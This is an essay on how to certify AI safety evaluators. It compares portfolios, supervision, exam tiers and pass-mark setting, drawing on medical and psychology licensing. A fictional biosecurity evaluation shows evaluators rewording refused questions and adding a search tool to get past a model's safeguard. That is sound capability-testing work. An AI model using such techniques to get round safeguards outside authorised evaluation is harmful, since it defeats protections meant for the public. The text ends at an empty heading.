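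Assessing portfolios takes a lot of skilled reading. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Portfolio Pathway update* reports that volunteers carried out just over 40 evaluations in 2025. Over a year, 28 psychiatrists joined the specialist register by portfolio, compared with 440 who had completed the approved training. A new body for AI evaluators would have to assess nearly all its candidates this way, with far fewer volunteers. If the body took as long as the GMC to reach a decision, the models in the portfolio would be out of date by then.

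#### Supervised evaluations

Supervised work gives better evidence of judgement than a portfolio, because the supervisor sees the decisions as the candidate makes them. It can also replace formal training. Since 2023, nine American states have dropped the requirement that doctors trained abroad repeat their residency, according to *More states eye removing requirements for foreign-trained physicians* in Becker's Hospital Review. Many of the state bills follow a model law from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank. The model law would require these doctors to pass the three Steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, find an American doctor to supervise them and work under a restricted licence for several years.

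Experienced people may need much less supervision. Australia has a fast route for some foreign specialists, who generally work under supervision for six months before they can register without conditions. Of the 46 who finished it in 2025, 96% did so within a year of applying, according to The Medical Republic's *Half of SIMG GPs now go through expedited registration rather than college*. A virologist with ten years of laboratory experience might likewise need only a short period of supervision while learning to test a model.

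Hours are a poor measure of experience in AI evaluation. The 3,000 supervised hours California requires of psychologists would equal 75 five-day evaluations at 40 hours each. An evaluator working inside a developer could log about 700 hours in four months without deciding what to test. A certifying body would do better to count complete evaluations and specify how they must differ. It might require three: one with a tight limit on queries, one of an AI agent that can use tools, and one where the candidate writes the conclusions herself.

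The shortage of supervisors is harder to solve. If 20 senior evaluators each took on two candidates a year, the first 200 certificates would take five years. Developers would also have to admit trainees to tests that involve secret models and dangerous information, and many would refuse. Some supervised work could use older or openly available models instead. The supervisor may already know what these models can do, and so can tell whether the candidate has missed something.

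In such a small field, the supervisor will often be the candidate's employer, who wants to advertise certified staff. A second assessor from another organisation could read the transcripts and question the candidate before the certifying body accepts the supervisor's assessment.

#### An examination open to anyone

The simplest alternative is to let anyone sit the examination, without requiring a degree or experience. Anyone may already sit the first American actuarial examinations. Open entry would help self-taught testers, people in countries without a large AI company, and specialists who want to move from another field. The certifying body would also not have to decide whether a physics degree is more relevant than a psychology degree.

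The examination is then the only check on a candidate's competence. Doctors spend 33 hours on the USMLE and still need years of supervised practice, so a day or two of testing can't show how an AI evaluator handles a four-week investigation or a developer who wants a finding removed.

Open entry also lets more unprepared people take the examination. Suppose a candidate who isn't competent has a 20% chance of passing on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, her chance of passing at least once in four is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With a limit of two attempts, it falls to 36%. An open examination therefore needs a lower limit on attempts than the USMLE's four, or a longer wait between them.

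| Substitute | Best evidence of | Who has an advantage | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | Work on real systems | Evaluators whose employers publish | Confidentiality and the assessors' time |
| Supervised evaluations | Judgement as the work unfolds | People who already know a supervisor | Few supervisors, and access to models |
| Open examination | A common minimum of knowledge and skill | People who do well in examinations | Too short to cover sustained work |

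Examinations, portfolios and supervised practice work better together. A certifying body could open its examination to everyone and give those who pass a provisional certificate. Like a first-year doctor in Britain, the holder could work on a team but not yet sign its report. She would earn the full certificate by submitting a portfolio or completing a set of supervised evaluations, so a shortage of supervisors wouldn't delay people who already have past work to submit.

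### Admitting the first evaluators

When a credential is new, nobody holds it yet, so people without it must assess the first candidates. New professions often deal with this by "grandfathering", which means admitting established practitioners without the full examination or training that later entrants will need. ABMS still allows this by letting its boards create a temporary route for doctors who gained their experience before a certificate in their specialty existed.

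Britain grandfathered its psychologists in 2009, when the Health Professions Council began to regulate titles such as "clinical psychologist". Practitioners on the lists of two existing professional bodies moved to the new register automatically. Others had three years to apply based on their experience, for instance by showing that they had practised safely and effectively for three of the previous five years. The new law didn't put established psychologists out of work, but the regulator had to trust earlier decisions by other people, and the public couldn't tell from the title which route a psychologist had taken.

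American emergency medicine made a smaller exception. After it became a recognised specialty in 1979, doctors who had worked in emergency departments for 7,000 hours over at least five years could skip the residency, but they still had to pass the board's examinations. The board closed this route in 1988. Doctors excluded by the deadline sued in 1990, arguing that the board was restricting competition. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005.

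Exceptions of this kind can affect a profession for decades. The American Osteopathic Association's *Osteopathic Board Certification* rules still make special provision for doctors who qualified before 1995 through practice instead of a residency.

Grandfathering, which exempts existing practitioners from new entry requirements, would be especially risky in AI evaluation because the people who write the first rules will be among those who benefit from them, and because long experience is weak evidence of competence. If the rule-writers were friends who exempted one another from the examination, a sceptical legislator would have good reason to ignore the certificate.

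Emergency medicine's approach suits AI evaluators better. A certifying body could waive the supervised evaluations, but not the examination, for people with a long record. The founders could split into two panels, each writing a version of the examination for the other to take, and examiners from fields such as nuclear safety and psychological testing could help mark them. The body should publish the closing date for the exception before it opens. Its public register should show how each person qualified, so that a buyer can tell a founder's certificate from one earned by the full route.

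## Dividing the credential into levels and specialties

Most professions divide their credentials into levels, specialties or both, because a buyer couldn't tell from a single certificate which holder was fit for which job. An AI safety evaluator who has just passed her first examination may be able to run a set of agreed tests, but she probably can't judge whether the results support releasing a model. Similarly, an expert on software flaws may know nothing about biological viruses.

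### Five ways to divide a credential

The cheapest way to divide the credential into levels is to set a harder examination for each one. Examinations reward study, and the certifying body can test people anywhere without needing access to secret models. However, candidates can pass by memorising leaked questions or taking a course that covers little except the examination, and they could reach the top level without ever testing a model.

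A body can instead count logged hours or cases, as the certification company PECB does for its AI auditors. This rewards time spent in the job, and people exaggerate what they log. In a survey of 601 German doctors, *Training in obstetrics and gynecology between reality and vision*, 65% of trainees and 39% of trainers said that people round up the required numbers in the logbook. *Evaluation of a surgical task sharing training programme's logbook system* compared 3,169 logbook entries by surgical trainees and graduates in Sierra Leone with hospital records, and found that 27% of the entries claimed more than the records supported. The logbooks also under-reported about a fifth of the hospital records checked, so carelessness probably explains some of the errors.

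*Surgical Case Logging*, a review of the practice in orthopaedics, notes that traditional logs often omit how difficult a case was and how much the trainee did alone. Similarly, an AI evaluator could truthfully log 40 hours while an automated test ran in the background.

Under a scheme based on supervision, people at each higher level may do more without a senior colleague watching. This rewards judgement that experienced people have seen firsthand, but a candidate can game it by picking a lenient colleague or an easy case.

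Another option is to grade the work by risk and require senior evaluators only where a mistake could do serious harm. This saves scarce experts for the jobs that need them, but it also creates an incentive to understate a job's risk. A developer who wanted a cheaper evaluation could call a test of hacking ability a routine check of coding skill.

Dividing the credential by subject rewards depth, but holders can use a certificate in one specialty to win work in a neighbouring one. For example, someone certified in testing models for hacking ability might win work protecting a developer's own computers from thieves.

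### The fullest proposal for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program with both levels and specialties. Everyone would start with a foundational tier covering AI systems, audit methodology and ethics. People could then add endorsements, which might include capability evaluation, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended), control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it pursues other goals), information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

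Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take limited roles in audits, such as technical analysis, partly to train newcomers. They also see universities as a large pool of potential auditors, since graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors often have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. The programme would give them supplementary training.

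Firms could earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and their quality management, and governments might require this accreditation before buying AI services. A separate oversight body for auditors would set baseline standards. The proposal has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose colleagues would be among the first candidates. Listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim.

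The order of the tiers suits auditors better than testers. Someone with only the foundational tier would know how an audit works but might never have shown that they can elicit a dangerous capability from a model. That skill would presumably come under the endorsement in capability evaluation. A body that certifies testers should examine elicitation at the foundational tier, because testers do it most days.

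Brundage and colleagues describe no tier above the foundational one and don't specify what evidence would earn an endorsement. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" grade audits rather than auditors, based on how far the auditor has to rely on the company's word, from heavy reliance at the lowest level to ruling out serious deception at the highest. A certifying body should give its own levels names instead of numbers, or buyers will assume that a "level 2" evaluator is the right person for a level 2 audit.

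Kalkar and colleagues recommend that an IVO's official designation apply to "defined categories of work, not universal competence". An organisation recognised for evaluating AI tutors in classrooms, for instance, wouldn't automatically be recognised for assessing a model's hacking abilities. If no organisation had all the expertise for a job, organisations could form a consortium or hire specialist subcontractors, with one lead organisation remaining accountable.

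Kalkar and colleagues wrote this rule for organisations, but a certifying body could apply it to people by listing on each certificate the kinds of evaluation it covers. Deciding how wide to make each category is harder. Evaluating a classroom tutor is very different from evaluating hacking ability, but evaluating a chatbot that answers questions about laboratory methods is similar to evaluating an agent that operates laboratory equipment. A reasonable test is whether someone competent in one kind of evaluation would notice the typical mistakes in the other. By this test, the chatbot and the agent probably belong in separate categories, because few people who have only marked written answers would think to check whether the agent could switch on a real machine.

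### Levels for people who use psychological tests

Psychologists have had to decide who may give a test, who may choose one and who may explain the results. The British Psychological Society's *Qualifications and fees* describes the society's three levels of qualification.

| Level | What the holder can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Test User | Give and score specific tests under supervision | May not choose tests or interpret scores beyond a standard report |
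| Test User | Work independently, decide whether to use a test, choose between tests and interpret specific ones | Understands the technical quality of tests but need not be able to construct them |
| Specialist in Test Use | Depending on her skills, construct tests, train others, advise on testing or give expert evidence in court | Available only for testing at work |

The first two levels come in separate educational, forensic and occupational versions. A prison employee who assesses the risk of reoffending therefore holds a different qualification from a recruiter. Adding a related skill costs less than starting again. The society charges £126 for the occupational qualification in ability testing, £66 for personality testing and £33 for a further personality test. Endorsements for AI evaluators could likewise be short additions to a common core.

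The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) sets out similar levels in *Performance Requirements, Context definitions and Knowledge & Skill specifications* (2013). An assessor rates the candidate from 0 to 3 on each requirement. A rating of 1 means competent under supervision, 2 means competent to work independently with a limited range of methods, and 3 means competent with a wide range and highly expert in at least one area. The middle and top levels both require a rating of at least 2 on every requirement, and the top level also requires 3s in the areas where the candidate claims expertise.

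Under this rule, a candidate can't make up for a serious weakness with a strength elsewhere. An otherwise excellent AI evaluator who scored 1 for safe test operation would stay under supervision until she improved. EFPA also has assessors record the settings in which they judged a candidate and decide whether these were varied enough to draw conclusions about the candidate's competence in other settings.

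AI evaluators can't copy the British society's boundary between the middle and top levels. The society can leave test construction to specialists at the top level because publishers supply the tests. An AI evaluator who works independently often has to write her own tests, so she needs that skill before she reaches the top level.

Test publishers control access by assigning levels to the tests rather than to the people who use them. Pearson's *Qualifications policy* lets anyone buy a level A test. To buy a level B test, a person needs a relevant master's degree or one of several alternatives, such as a healthcare licence. Level C tests take the most skill to interpret and require a doctorate, a relevant licence or certification, or full membership of a suitable professional body. A "Qualified User" takes responsibility for how people use the test, and less qualified staff may give or score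 some tests under the Qualified User's supervision.

Pearson can enforce the policy by refusing to sell tests to unqualified buyers, although a buyer can qualify for level B just by working for an accredited institution, which reveals little about the buyer. AI evaluators don't need to buy their prompts, so no seller could enforce a credential for them in the same way. But some institutes keep hazardous biology questions private, and they could share them only with people who hold a biosecurity endorsement. Evaluators would then have a reason to earn the endorsement even without a new law.

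### Clearing people task by task

A surgical trainee may be ready to remove an appendix alone long before she can safely operate on a colon. Doctors who train residents increasingly divide the job into "entrustable professional activities", pieces of work that a supervisor can hand over one at a time. On the usual five-step scale, a trainee first watches, then does the task with a supervisor in the room, then with one on call, then unsupervised, and finally supervises others.

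ABMS (2026) reports that the American surgery and paediatrics boards plan to use entrustment in their initial certification decisions by 2028. General surgery has 18 core activities and general paediatrics has 12. The American Board of Surgery asks a committee in each residency programme to record a decision on every activity, based on small assessments from the previous six months. Applicants for the board's 2028 qualifying examination will have to submit a profile covering all the activities.

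*The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings of 9,966 American surgical residents. In the second year of training, more than half of those with enough ratings needed only indirect supervision, or none, when operating on soft-tissue infections. More than half reached this point in the third year for appendicitis and gallbladder disease, and in the fourth for colon disease and inguinal hernia. A single "third-year" level would therefore have overstated the typical resident's readiness for some operations and understated it for others.

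In an AI evaluation, supervisors could let trainees take over running an agreed test, building a sealed test environment, deciding when to stop elicitation and writing the conclusions. They would also judge each trainee's character. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, which introduces the method to medical physicists, takes into account three things that a written examination can hardly test: whether a trainee presents results honestly, admits mistakes and knows when to ask for help.

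Trainees have learned to game this method too. *Motivations for Entrustable Professional Activity Assessment* (2024) reports a survey of 107 residents at the University of Alberta, where residents ask supervisors to assess them. Most (89%) asked for assessments mainly because their programme required them. In interviews, some residents described choosing a supervisor who had seen them do well.

Ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. In *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026) note that differences between supervisors often explain more of the variation in scores than differences between trainees. They compare a formal entrustment decision to a licence for one activity, and advise that a team make the decision using several kinds of evidence.

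Requiring a fixed number of sign-offs can also clear people for work that is harder than, or different from, what they were observed doing. In a South Australian hospital service, trainee pharmacists need at least ten observations at the "on call" step for each core task. Al-Diery, Marotti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Numbers*, spoke to 16 of them. One had earned all ten for discharges on simple cases, with patients who went home with one or two medicines, and was already signed off but "nowhere near competent" when complicated discharges came later. Another said that clearance earned in general medicine carried over to cancer care. The study is small and covers one employer, but a certifying body for AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake if it counted evaluations without considering how they differed.

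In AI evaluation, the certifying body could choose for itself which transcripts to inspect, but the field offers far fewer chances to observe people at work than surgery does. American surgeons had collected more than 525,000 small assessments by October 2025, according to SAGES (2025), a society of surgeons. A senior AI evaluator may see a colleague lead only a few biosecurity evaluations a year. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* found that supervisors' trust in medical students matched the students' rated skill more closely for tasks the students had more opportunity to practise. AI evaluators should therefore be certified on a handful of broad tasks, each closely reviewed, instead of 18.

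### One biosecurity evaluation divided among three levels

In this fictional example, a developer gives an evaluation firm ten working days to find out whether a new AI model would help someone with undergraduate knowledge of biology make a dangerous pathogen. The rules in the example are one way to combine the credentialing models above.

| Level | What she may do | What she may not do | Evidence needed to reach the level |
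|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant evaluator | Run agreed tests under supervision and record the results | Choose or change a test, or interpret results | A pass in the general examination, with minimum marks for safe test operation and ethics |
| Evaluator | Design tests, decide when to stop elicitation and draft findings | Sign the overall conclusion | Three supervised evaluations of different kinds, or an equivalent portfolio, with transcripts chosen and read by an outside assessor |
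| Lead evaluator | Approve the plan, supervise the team and sign the conclusion | Sign alone outside her endorsements | Two evaluations that she designed, one that she led under an existing lead, and a test case whose answer the examiners know |

The firm sends one person from each level, and the evaluator holds a biosecurity endorsement. It also hires a university virologist, who has no credential, to mark the model's answers without seeing the other results. Brundage and colleagues have this kind of limited role in mind.

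On the first day, the evaluator proposes 200 written questions and a set of longer planning tasks. The lead approves the plan on the condition that, if the model refuses a question, the team will try other wordings before recording a result. The assistant then confirms that the test environment has no route to the internet and starts the runs. Anyone on the team, including the virologist, may stop a run that looks unsafe, and nobody should need a certificate to do so.

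The model answers 140 of the 200 questions and refuses 60. The virologist marks 112 of the answers correct, which gives a score of 80% on the questions answered, or 56% if refusals count as failures. The assistant reports both figures and passes the refusals to the evaluator, who has to decide whether the model didn't know the answers or was held back by a safeguard that a determined user could get round. After she changes the wording and adds a search tool, the model answers most of the 60.

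By the tenth day, the team has good evidence about the model's written advice but none about whether that advice would help a person at a laboratory bench. The developer wants the report to conclude that the model offers "no meaningful help". The lead refuses and signs a statement that the model gives accurate written help with several steps and that the team couldn't test whether that help works in practice. She has no biosecurity endorsement, so the evaluator countersigns the biological findings, but the lead remains accountable for the whole report.

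Promotion depends on decisions like these. The assistant's supervised work would count in her favour because she separated refusals from wrong answers. Before promoting the evaluator to lead, a panel would want to see her reject an unsupported conclusion herself, and at least one panel member should come from outside her firm.

### The case against tiers

Combining three levels with the six endorsements that Brundage and colleagues suggest would make 18 combinations. If 500 evaluators sought certification, each combination would average about 28 people, and some would have only two or three. An examiner in biosecurity might know every candidate and compete with half their employers. The British Psychological Society offers its top level in only one of its three areas of testing, and AI evaluation is a much newer field.

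Dividing the credential finely could also stop a firm's work. If a firm with 30 staff had only one lead with a biosecurity endorsement and she resigned, it couldn't sign a biosecurity report until it replaced her, and the few qualified replacements might all work for developers. Having an outside specialist countersign the report or do the biosecurity work as a subcontractor reduces this risk, though the specialist may know little about the rest of the evaluation.

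A new body could avoid most of the problem by starting with one general examination and endorsements in biosecurity and cybersecurity, the subjects where an evaluator's ignorance is most likely to ruin a test. Promotion from evaluator to lead would depend on reviewed work, not an examination. The body would then write three examinations instead of 18. It could add an endorsement in alignment once enough people work in that field to provide independent examiners.

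The other objection is that firms will sell the lower tier as if it were the higher one. British medicine has had this problem with physician associates, who work with doctors but have less training. Leng's *Independent review of the physician associate and anaesthesia associate roles* examined whether the roles were safe and effective in England. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reports that patients could remain confused about whom they had seen even after the associate introduced herself, and that the title was seen as one cause. Leng recommended the name "physician assistant", along with distinctive clothing, lanyards and badges. Streeting (2025), then health secretary, accepted all 18 recommendations.

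Readers of an AI evaluation never meet the evaluator, so they have even less basis than patients for judging that person's qualifications. If the lowest tier were called "Certified AI Safety Evaluator (Foundational)", firms would soon drop the last word from their brochures. A firm could then truthfully advertise that all its staff were certified even if none of them was qualified to design a test.

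The certifying body could reserve the word "certified" for evaluators and leads, and list assistants publicly as trainees. It could also require every report to state each person's level, endorsements and role in the work. Buyers could check levels and endorsements in a public register, as they can with the British Psychological Society's Register of Qualifications in Test Use. Many buyers won't check, so the title itself has to be accurate.

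Even a small profession needs at least one clear division, between people who may help with an evaluation and people who may sign it. A single certificate would avoid confusion between tiers, but it would need a single standard. A certificate that newcomers could earn would be weak evidence that someone should sign a report about biological weapons, and one strict enough for that purpose would exclude the assistants who have to become the next leads.

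## Building the examination and setting the pass mark

After a certifying body has a blueprint and has decided who may sit the examination, it must write the tasks and set the pass mark. Written questions are cheap and give consistent scores, but someone can answer them well and still be careless with a live model. Practical tasks are closer to the job, but they cost so much more that American medicine has abandoned a practical licensing examination twice, in 1964 and in 2021.

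### From knowing to doing

Medical examiners often use Miller's pyramid to choose assessment formats. *The assessment of professional competence* (van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) uses the pyramid to sort assessments into four levels. From bottom to top, a candidate *knows* something, *knows how* to apply it, *shows how* while an examiner watches, and *does* it in her ordinary work.

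Elicitation illustrates the four levels. At the first, an AI evaluator knows that a model can fail a task nine times and succeed on the tenth. At the second, she knows how to choose a sensible next attempt after reading a log of twelve failures. At the third, she shows how in the examination room by getting a model to finish a task it failed at first. The fourth is what she does in a real evaluation, when the developer is waiting for the report and nobody is grading her.

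Multiple-choice questions suit the bottom level, and they can suit the second if they start from a case. Van der Vleuten and colleagues found that the problem put to a candidate matters more than the format of the answer. Scores on long written patient cases correlated strongly with scores on multiple-choice questions. To test judgement, an examiner therefore needs a good scenario more than an essay. For example, she could describe a team that gave a model one attempt at each of 40 hacking tasks, all of which it failed, and ask what the team should do before it reports.

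Medicine tests the third level with observed practical stations. Candidates move from room to room and handle a different problem in each, often with an actor playing the patient. To test the fourth level, assessors must look at real work, either by watching it or by going through the records with the person who did it.

### How reliable each format is, and what it costs

Performance on one medical case poorly predicts performance on the next, even within the same specialty. This is probably true of AI evaluation too, since someone who spots a model cheating on a coding task may still mistake a refusal for ignorance. Score reliability therefore depends mostly on how many different problems a candidate faces. Van der Vleuten and colleagues put the minimum at three to four hours of testing.

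*Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) collects reliability estimates for several examination formats. Examiners often treat 0.80 as the lowest acceptable reliability and expect a higher value from a licensing examination.

| Format | Level | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Knows, knows how | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.93 (probably 0.87) | 0.93 |
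| Short case with a written answer | Knows how | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Oral examination on cases | Knows how | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Observed practical stations | Shows how | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Observed real consultation, then short oral | Does | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The figures follow a standard formula: if one hour of testing has reliability *r*, then *k* hours have reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For practical stations, four hours have a reliability of 4 × 0.54 / (1 + 3 × 0.54), or 0.82. For multiple choice, the formula gives 0.87, so the published four-hour figure of 0.93 looks like a misprint.

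Each row rests on a single study, and the studies had different designs, so the table can't show which format is best. Practical stations are often less reliable than the table suggests. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* puts most of their reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.6. One surgical examination got above 0.8 in three hours, but it needed 38 stations of about four and a half minutes each, which is hardly long enough to read an AI model's transcript. The paper describes an alternative with eight stations over four hours.

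Subjective marking can be as reliable as a checklist, provided that several examiners each assess the candidate on different problems. Examiners' overall ratings also distinguish experts from novices better than detailed checklists do. When van der Vleuten's own medical school introduced practical stations, students memorised the checklists. AI evaluators could just as easily memorise stock answers, such as "I would check for contamination", and repeat them at every station.

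Fees give a rough idea of what an examination costs to run. Since April 2026, doctors from abroad who take Britain's two-part PLAB test have paid £283 for the written part and £1,036 for the practical part, according to the GMC's *Fees for doctors*. Reviewing candidates' real work takes even more people. In *Composite reliability of workplace-based assessment of international medical graduates* (2017), 99 trained assessors followed 142 doctors for six months each and completed 2,711 case discussions and short observed examinations, about 19 per doctor. The results were reliable, but there aren't 99 assessors available for this work in AI evaluation.

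*Comparability of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs) and Written Tests*, a review of studies of medical trainees, could not confirm that practical stations are worth the extra money. It found generally low correlations between practical and written scores, which might mean that the stations test something different or only that their scores are noisy. For example, if a practical test has a reliability of 0.55 and a written one 0.80, their scores would correlate at only about √(0.55 × 0.80), or 0.66, even if both tested the same ability.

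### Two skills examinations that their professions rejected

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth suggest judging an assessment by multiplying its reliability, validity, effect on learning, acceptability and affordability. They mean this as a way of thinking, not a calculation. Because the factors are multiplied, an examination that scores close to zero on acceptability is useless however reliable and valid it is.

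In the first American national medical examination, in 1916, candidates examined real patients at the bedside. By the late 1950s, studies had found that results depended more on the examiner than on the candidate, and the National Board of Medical Examiners dropped the bedside part in 1964 (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021, *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination*). For the next 40 years, American students could get a licence without passing a national test of clinical skills.

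The USMLE added its Step 2 Clinical Skills examination in 2004. *Making the grade* describes how candidates saw 12 actors playing patients and had to pass separately on clinical work, communication and spoken English. Students objected from the start, and in 2016 more than 16,000 people signed a petition to end the exam. By 2020 it cost Americans $1,300, plus travel to one of six sites, and gave them almost no feedback. In 2019, 95% of candidates from American and Canadian MD schools passed at the first attempt, according to *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Tsichlis and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost over $1.1 million to find one American student who failed more than once.

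The pandemic stopped the examination in March 2020. In May its owners planned to bring back something "appreciably better" within 12 to 18 months, but they gave up on 26 January 2021 (USMLE, 2021). They had considered an online version, but it would have left out the physical examination, cost almost as much, and raised problems with supervision and internet connections. David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards said in a USMLE (2021) podcast that COVID, cost and doubts about value all contributed to the decision, and that no single factor settled it. Canada also tried to move its practical examination online and then cancelled it, according to *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions*.

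A high pass rate is weaker evidence that an examination is useless than the students thought. In a pilot of an earlier version, which was only for graduates of foreign medical schools, 32% failed. After that version became compulsory in 1998, 97% passed, largely because weaker candidates stopped applying. Educators also told the AAMC that the examination had pushed medical schools to teach clinical skills, and that schools are reluctant to fail their own students. Supporters said much less about its validity. After more than 15 years, the National Board had published two studies linking scores to later performance, and the links were modest.

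Psychology's attempt to add a skills test to its licensing examination, the EPPP, ended before the test became compulsory. ASPPB, the association of psychology licensing boards, announced the test in 2015 as a second part of the examination. According to the California Board of Psychology's *EPPP Part 2/Integrated EPPP*, the association made it optional in 2018, then decided in 2022 to require it from 1 January 2026. A state that wanted to keep the knowledge test would have had to adopt the skills test too.

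Each attempt cost $450, and critics said that ASPPB hadn't shown the test was valid or necessary. In June 2024 the Texas psychology board complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the requirement broke antitrust law. Texas also led several states in exploring a rival examination, according to *ASPPB gives up on requiring Psychology licensing boards to use the EPPP*, a Psychotherapy Notes blog post by a long-standing critic of such tests. ASPPB dropped the requirement on 22 October 2024.

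At the end of 2026, most candidates still take only the knowledge test, though states can choose to add the skills test. ASPPB plans to try out a combined examination in March and April 2027, set its pass mark and launch it that autumn. Candidates who have failed either of the old parts can retake it until 31 March 2028. ASPPB says that from 1 April 2028 the combined version will be the only one available and will cost $650. It will fit into a single day and include video, audio and sets of questions that each cover one scenario. Candidates will pass or fail on their total score, so strong knowledge could make up for weak skills, which the medical examination did not allow.

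A credentialing body for AI evaluators has one advantage over both, because its practical examination needs no actors or physical exams and candidates could take it at an ordinary supervised test centre. It could still repeat the other mistakes. The body should make the practical part voluntary for the first few sittings, publish how the scores compare with assessors' judgements of the same people's real work, and only then require it. Detailed feedback would cost little and resolve one of the students' stronger complaints.

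### Setting a pass mark with the Angoff method

A score of 70% on a hard paper shows more ability than 70% on an easy one, so examiners can't simply set the pass mark at 70%. Many use the Angoff method instead. The General Medical Council (GMC) uses a version of it for the written PLAB test, so that the pass mark changes with the difficulty of each paper.

Each judge on a panel pictures a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Judges who struggle with that can imagine 100 such candidates and guess how many would get the question right, as *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains.

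Suppose eight judges are setting the pass mark for a 50-question exam for AI evaluators. In one question, a model behaved well in all of 60 test runs, and the candidate must work out the highest rate of misbehaviour that these results can't rule out (about 5%). The judges' estimates for this question are 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. Their average, 0.70, is added to the pass mark. Adding up each judge's estimates for all 50 questions gives the following totals.

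| Judge | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correct answers | 31.0 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 33.8 | 34.3 | 35.1 | 36.1 | 33.6 |

Scores are whole numbers, so the judges' average of 33.6 is rounded up to a pass mark of 34. The pass mark would still be 34 without the strictest judge or the most lenient one. But a different panel of eight might have chosen 33 or 35, because these judges' ratings vary enough to give their average a standard error of about 0.6. *Standard setting* cites recommended panel sizes ranging from five to 30 judges.

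In a common variation, judges see one another's estimates and then vote again, which brings the estimates closer together. But *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion didn't bring the estimates closer to how candidates performed, so a panel can agree and still be wrong. One reason is that judges picture different people when they think of a borderline candidate, a problem that *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* describes as perhaps the method's most serious.

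This problem is likely to be worse in AI evaluation, because the first judges will be leading specialists who rarely work with anyone borderline. Before setting the pass mark, the panel should write a description of a barely competent evaluator. Such a person might, for instance, reliably separate refusals from wrong answers, but need a colleague to suggest checking the AI model that scored the responses. The credentialing body could later compare the pass mark with the exam scores of people whose supervised evaluations only just satisfied an assessor.

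Employers who are short of staff will want a lower pass mark, but Melconian notes that the American testing standards require the mark to reflect competence, not the number of people someone would like to certify.

### What an error of 2.5 questions does near the line

If a candidate could take many equivalent versions of the examination, her scores would vary around an average, called her true score. If the examination has a reliability of 0.80 and candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 5.6 questions, the standard error of measurement is 5.6 × √(1 − 0.80), or 2.5 questions, so about two thirds of her scores would fall within 2.5 questions of her true score.

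The table shows the chance of passing at two different marks, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution.

| True score out of 50 | Chance of passing at 34 | Chance of passing at 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8% | Under 1% |
| 32 | 27% | 4% |
| 34 | 58% | 16% |
| 36 | 84% | 42% |
| 38 | 96% | 73% |

With the pass mark at 34, more than a quarter of candidates whose true score is 32 would pass, and about one in six of those whose true score is 36 would fail. The higher mark of 37 comes from adding one standard error to 34 and rounding up. A review advised the GMC to keep adding one standard error for the practical part of PLAB, because people who pass by luck or through repeated attempts put patients at risk. But a mark of 37 would fail most candidates whose true score is 36, which is two questions above the standard the judges set.

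The calculation also has to be right. Pulse reports a dispute over the examination for British family doctors, in which candidates have 12 simulated consultations and get three marks for each. A group of academics argues that the Royal College of General Practitioners treated the 36 marks as independent. That would make the examination look more reliable than it is, shrink the standard error and lower the pass mark by two or three marks. Examiners of AI evaluators could easily do the same by treating five marks for one transcript as independent.

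Scores on small sections of a paper have proportionally larger errors. Safe test operation makes up 16% of the example blueprint, so it would get eight of the 50 questions. If the error is spread evenly, the standard error on those eight is 2.5 × √(8/50), or one question. A candidate with a true score of 6.5 out of eight would score below a minimum of six about 16% of the time. The body would do better to apply that minimum to the practical part, where it can watch what the candidate does.

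### Counting the wrong decisions

An examination can pass people who aren't competent and fail people who are. Suppose 200 people sit it and 120 of them are competent. It passes 85% of the competent candidates and 20% of the others.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Not competent | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 118 | 82 | 200 |

Of the 118 people with a new certificate, 16, or about one in seven, shouldn't have one. That share also depends on who applies. If open entry attracted a weaker group, with only 60 competent people among the 200, 79 people would pass the same examination, and 28 of them, more than a third, would not be competent.

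A stricter pass mark reduces wrong passes but fails more competent candidates. Suppose it passes 70% of the competent candidates and 10% of the rest. Wrong passes then fall from 16 to 8, while wrong failures rise from 18 to 36. Because the change prevents 8 wrong passes but adds 18 wrong failures, it is worthwhile only if a wrong pass does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a wrong failure.

Retakes have the opposite effect. If everyone who failed the original examination retook it once with the same chance of passing, about 117 of the 120 competent candidates would be certified, along with 29 of the other 80. One in five certificates would then go to someone unqualified. Competent candidates who failed the first time would lose some time and pay a second fee, and the public would get 13 more unqualified evaluators.

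The harm from passing someone wrongly depends on what the certificate allows them to do. An assistant who runs agreed tests under supervision has colleagues who may catch her mistakes, but the person who signs a report on biological weapons often has no such check. A body could reasonably use a pass mark of 34 for the general examination and be much stricter when it reviews someone's work for promotion to lead.

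### A practical examination for AI evaluators

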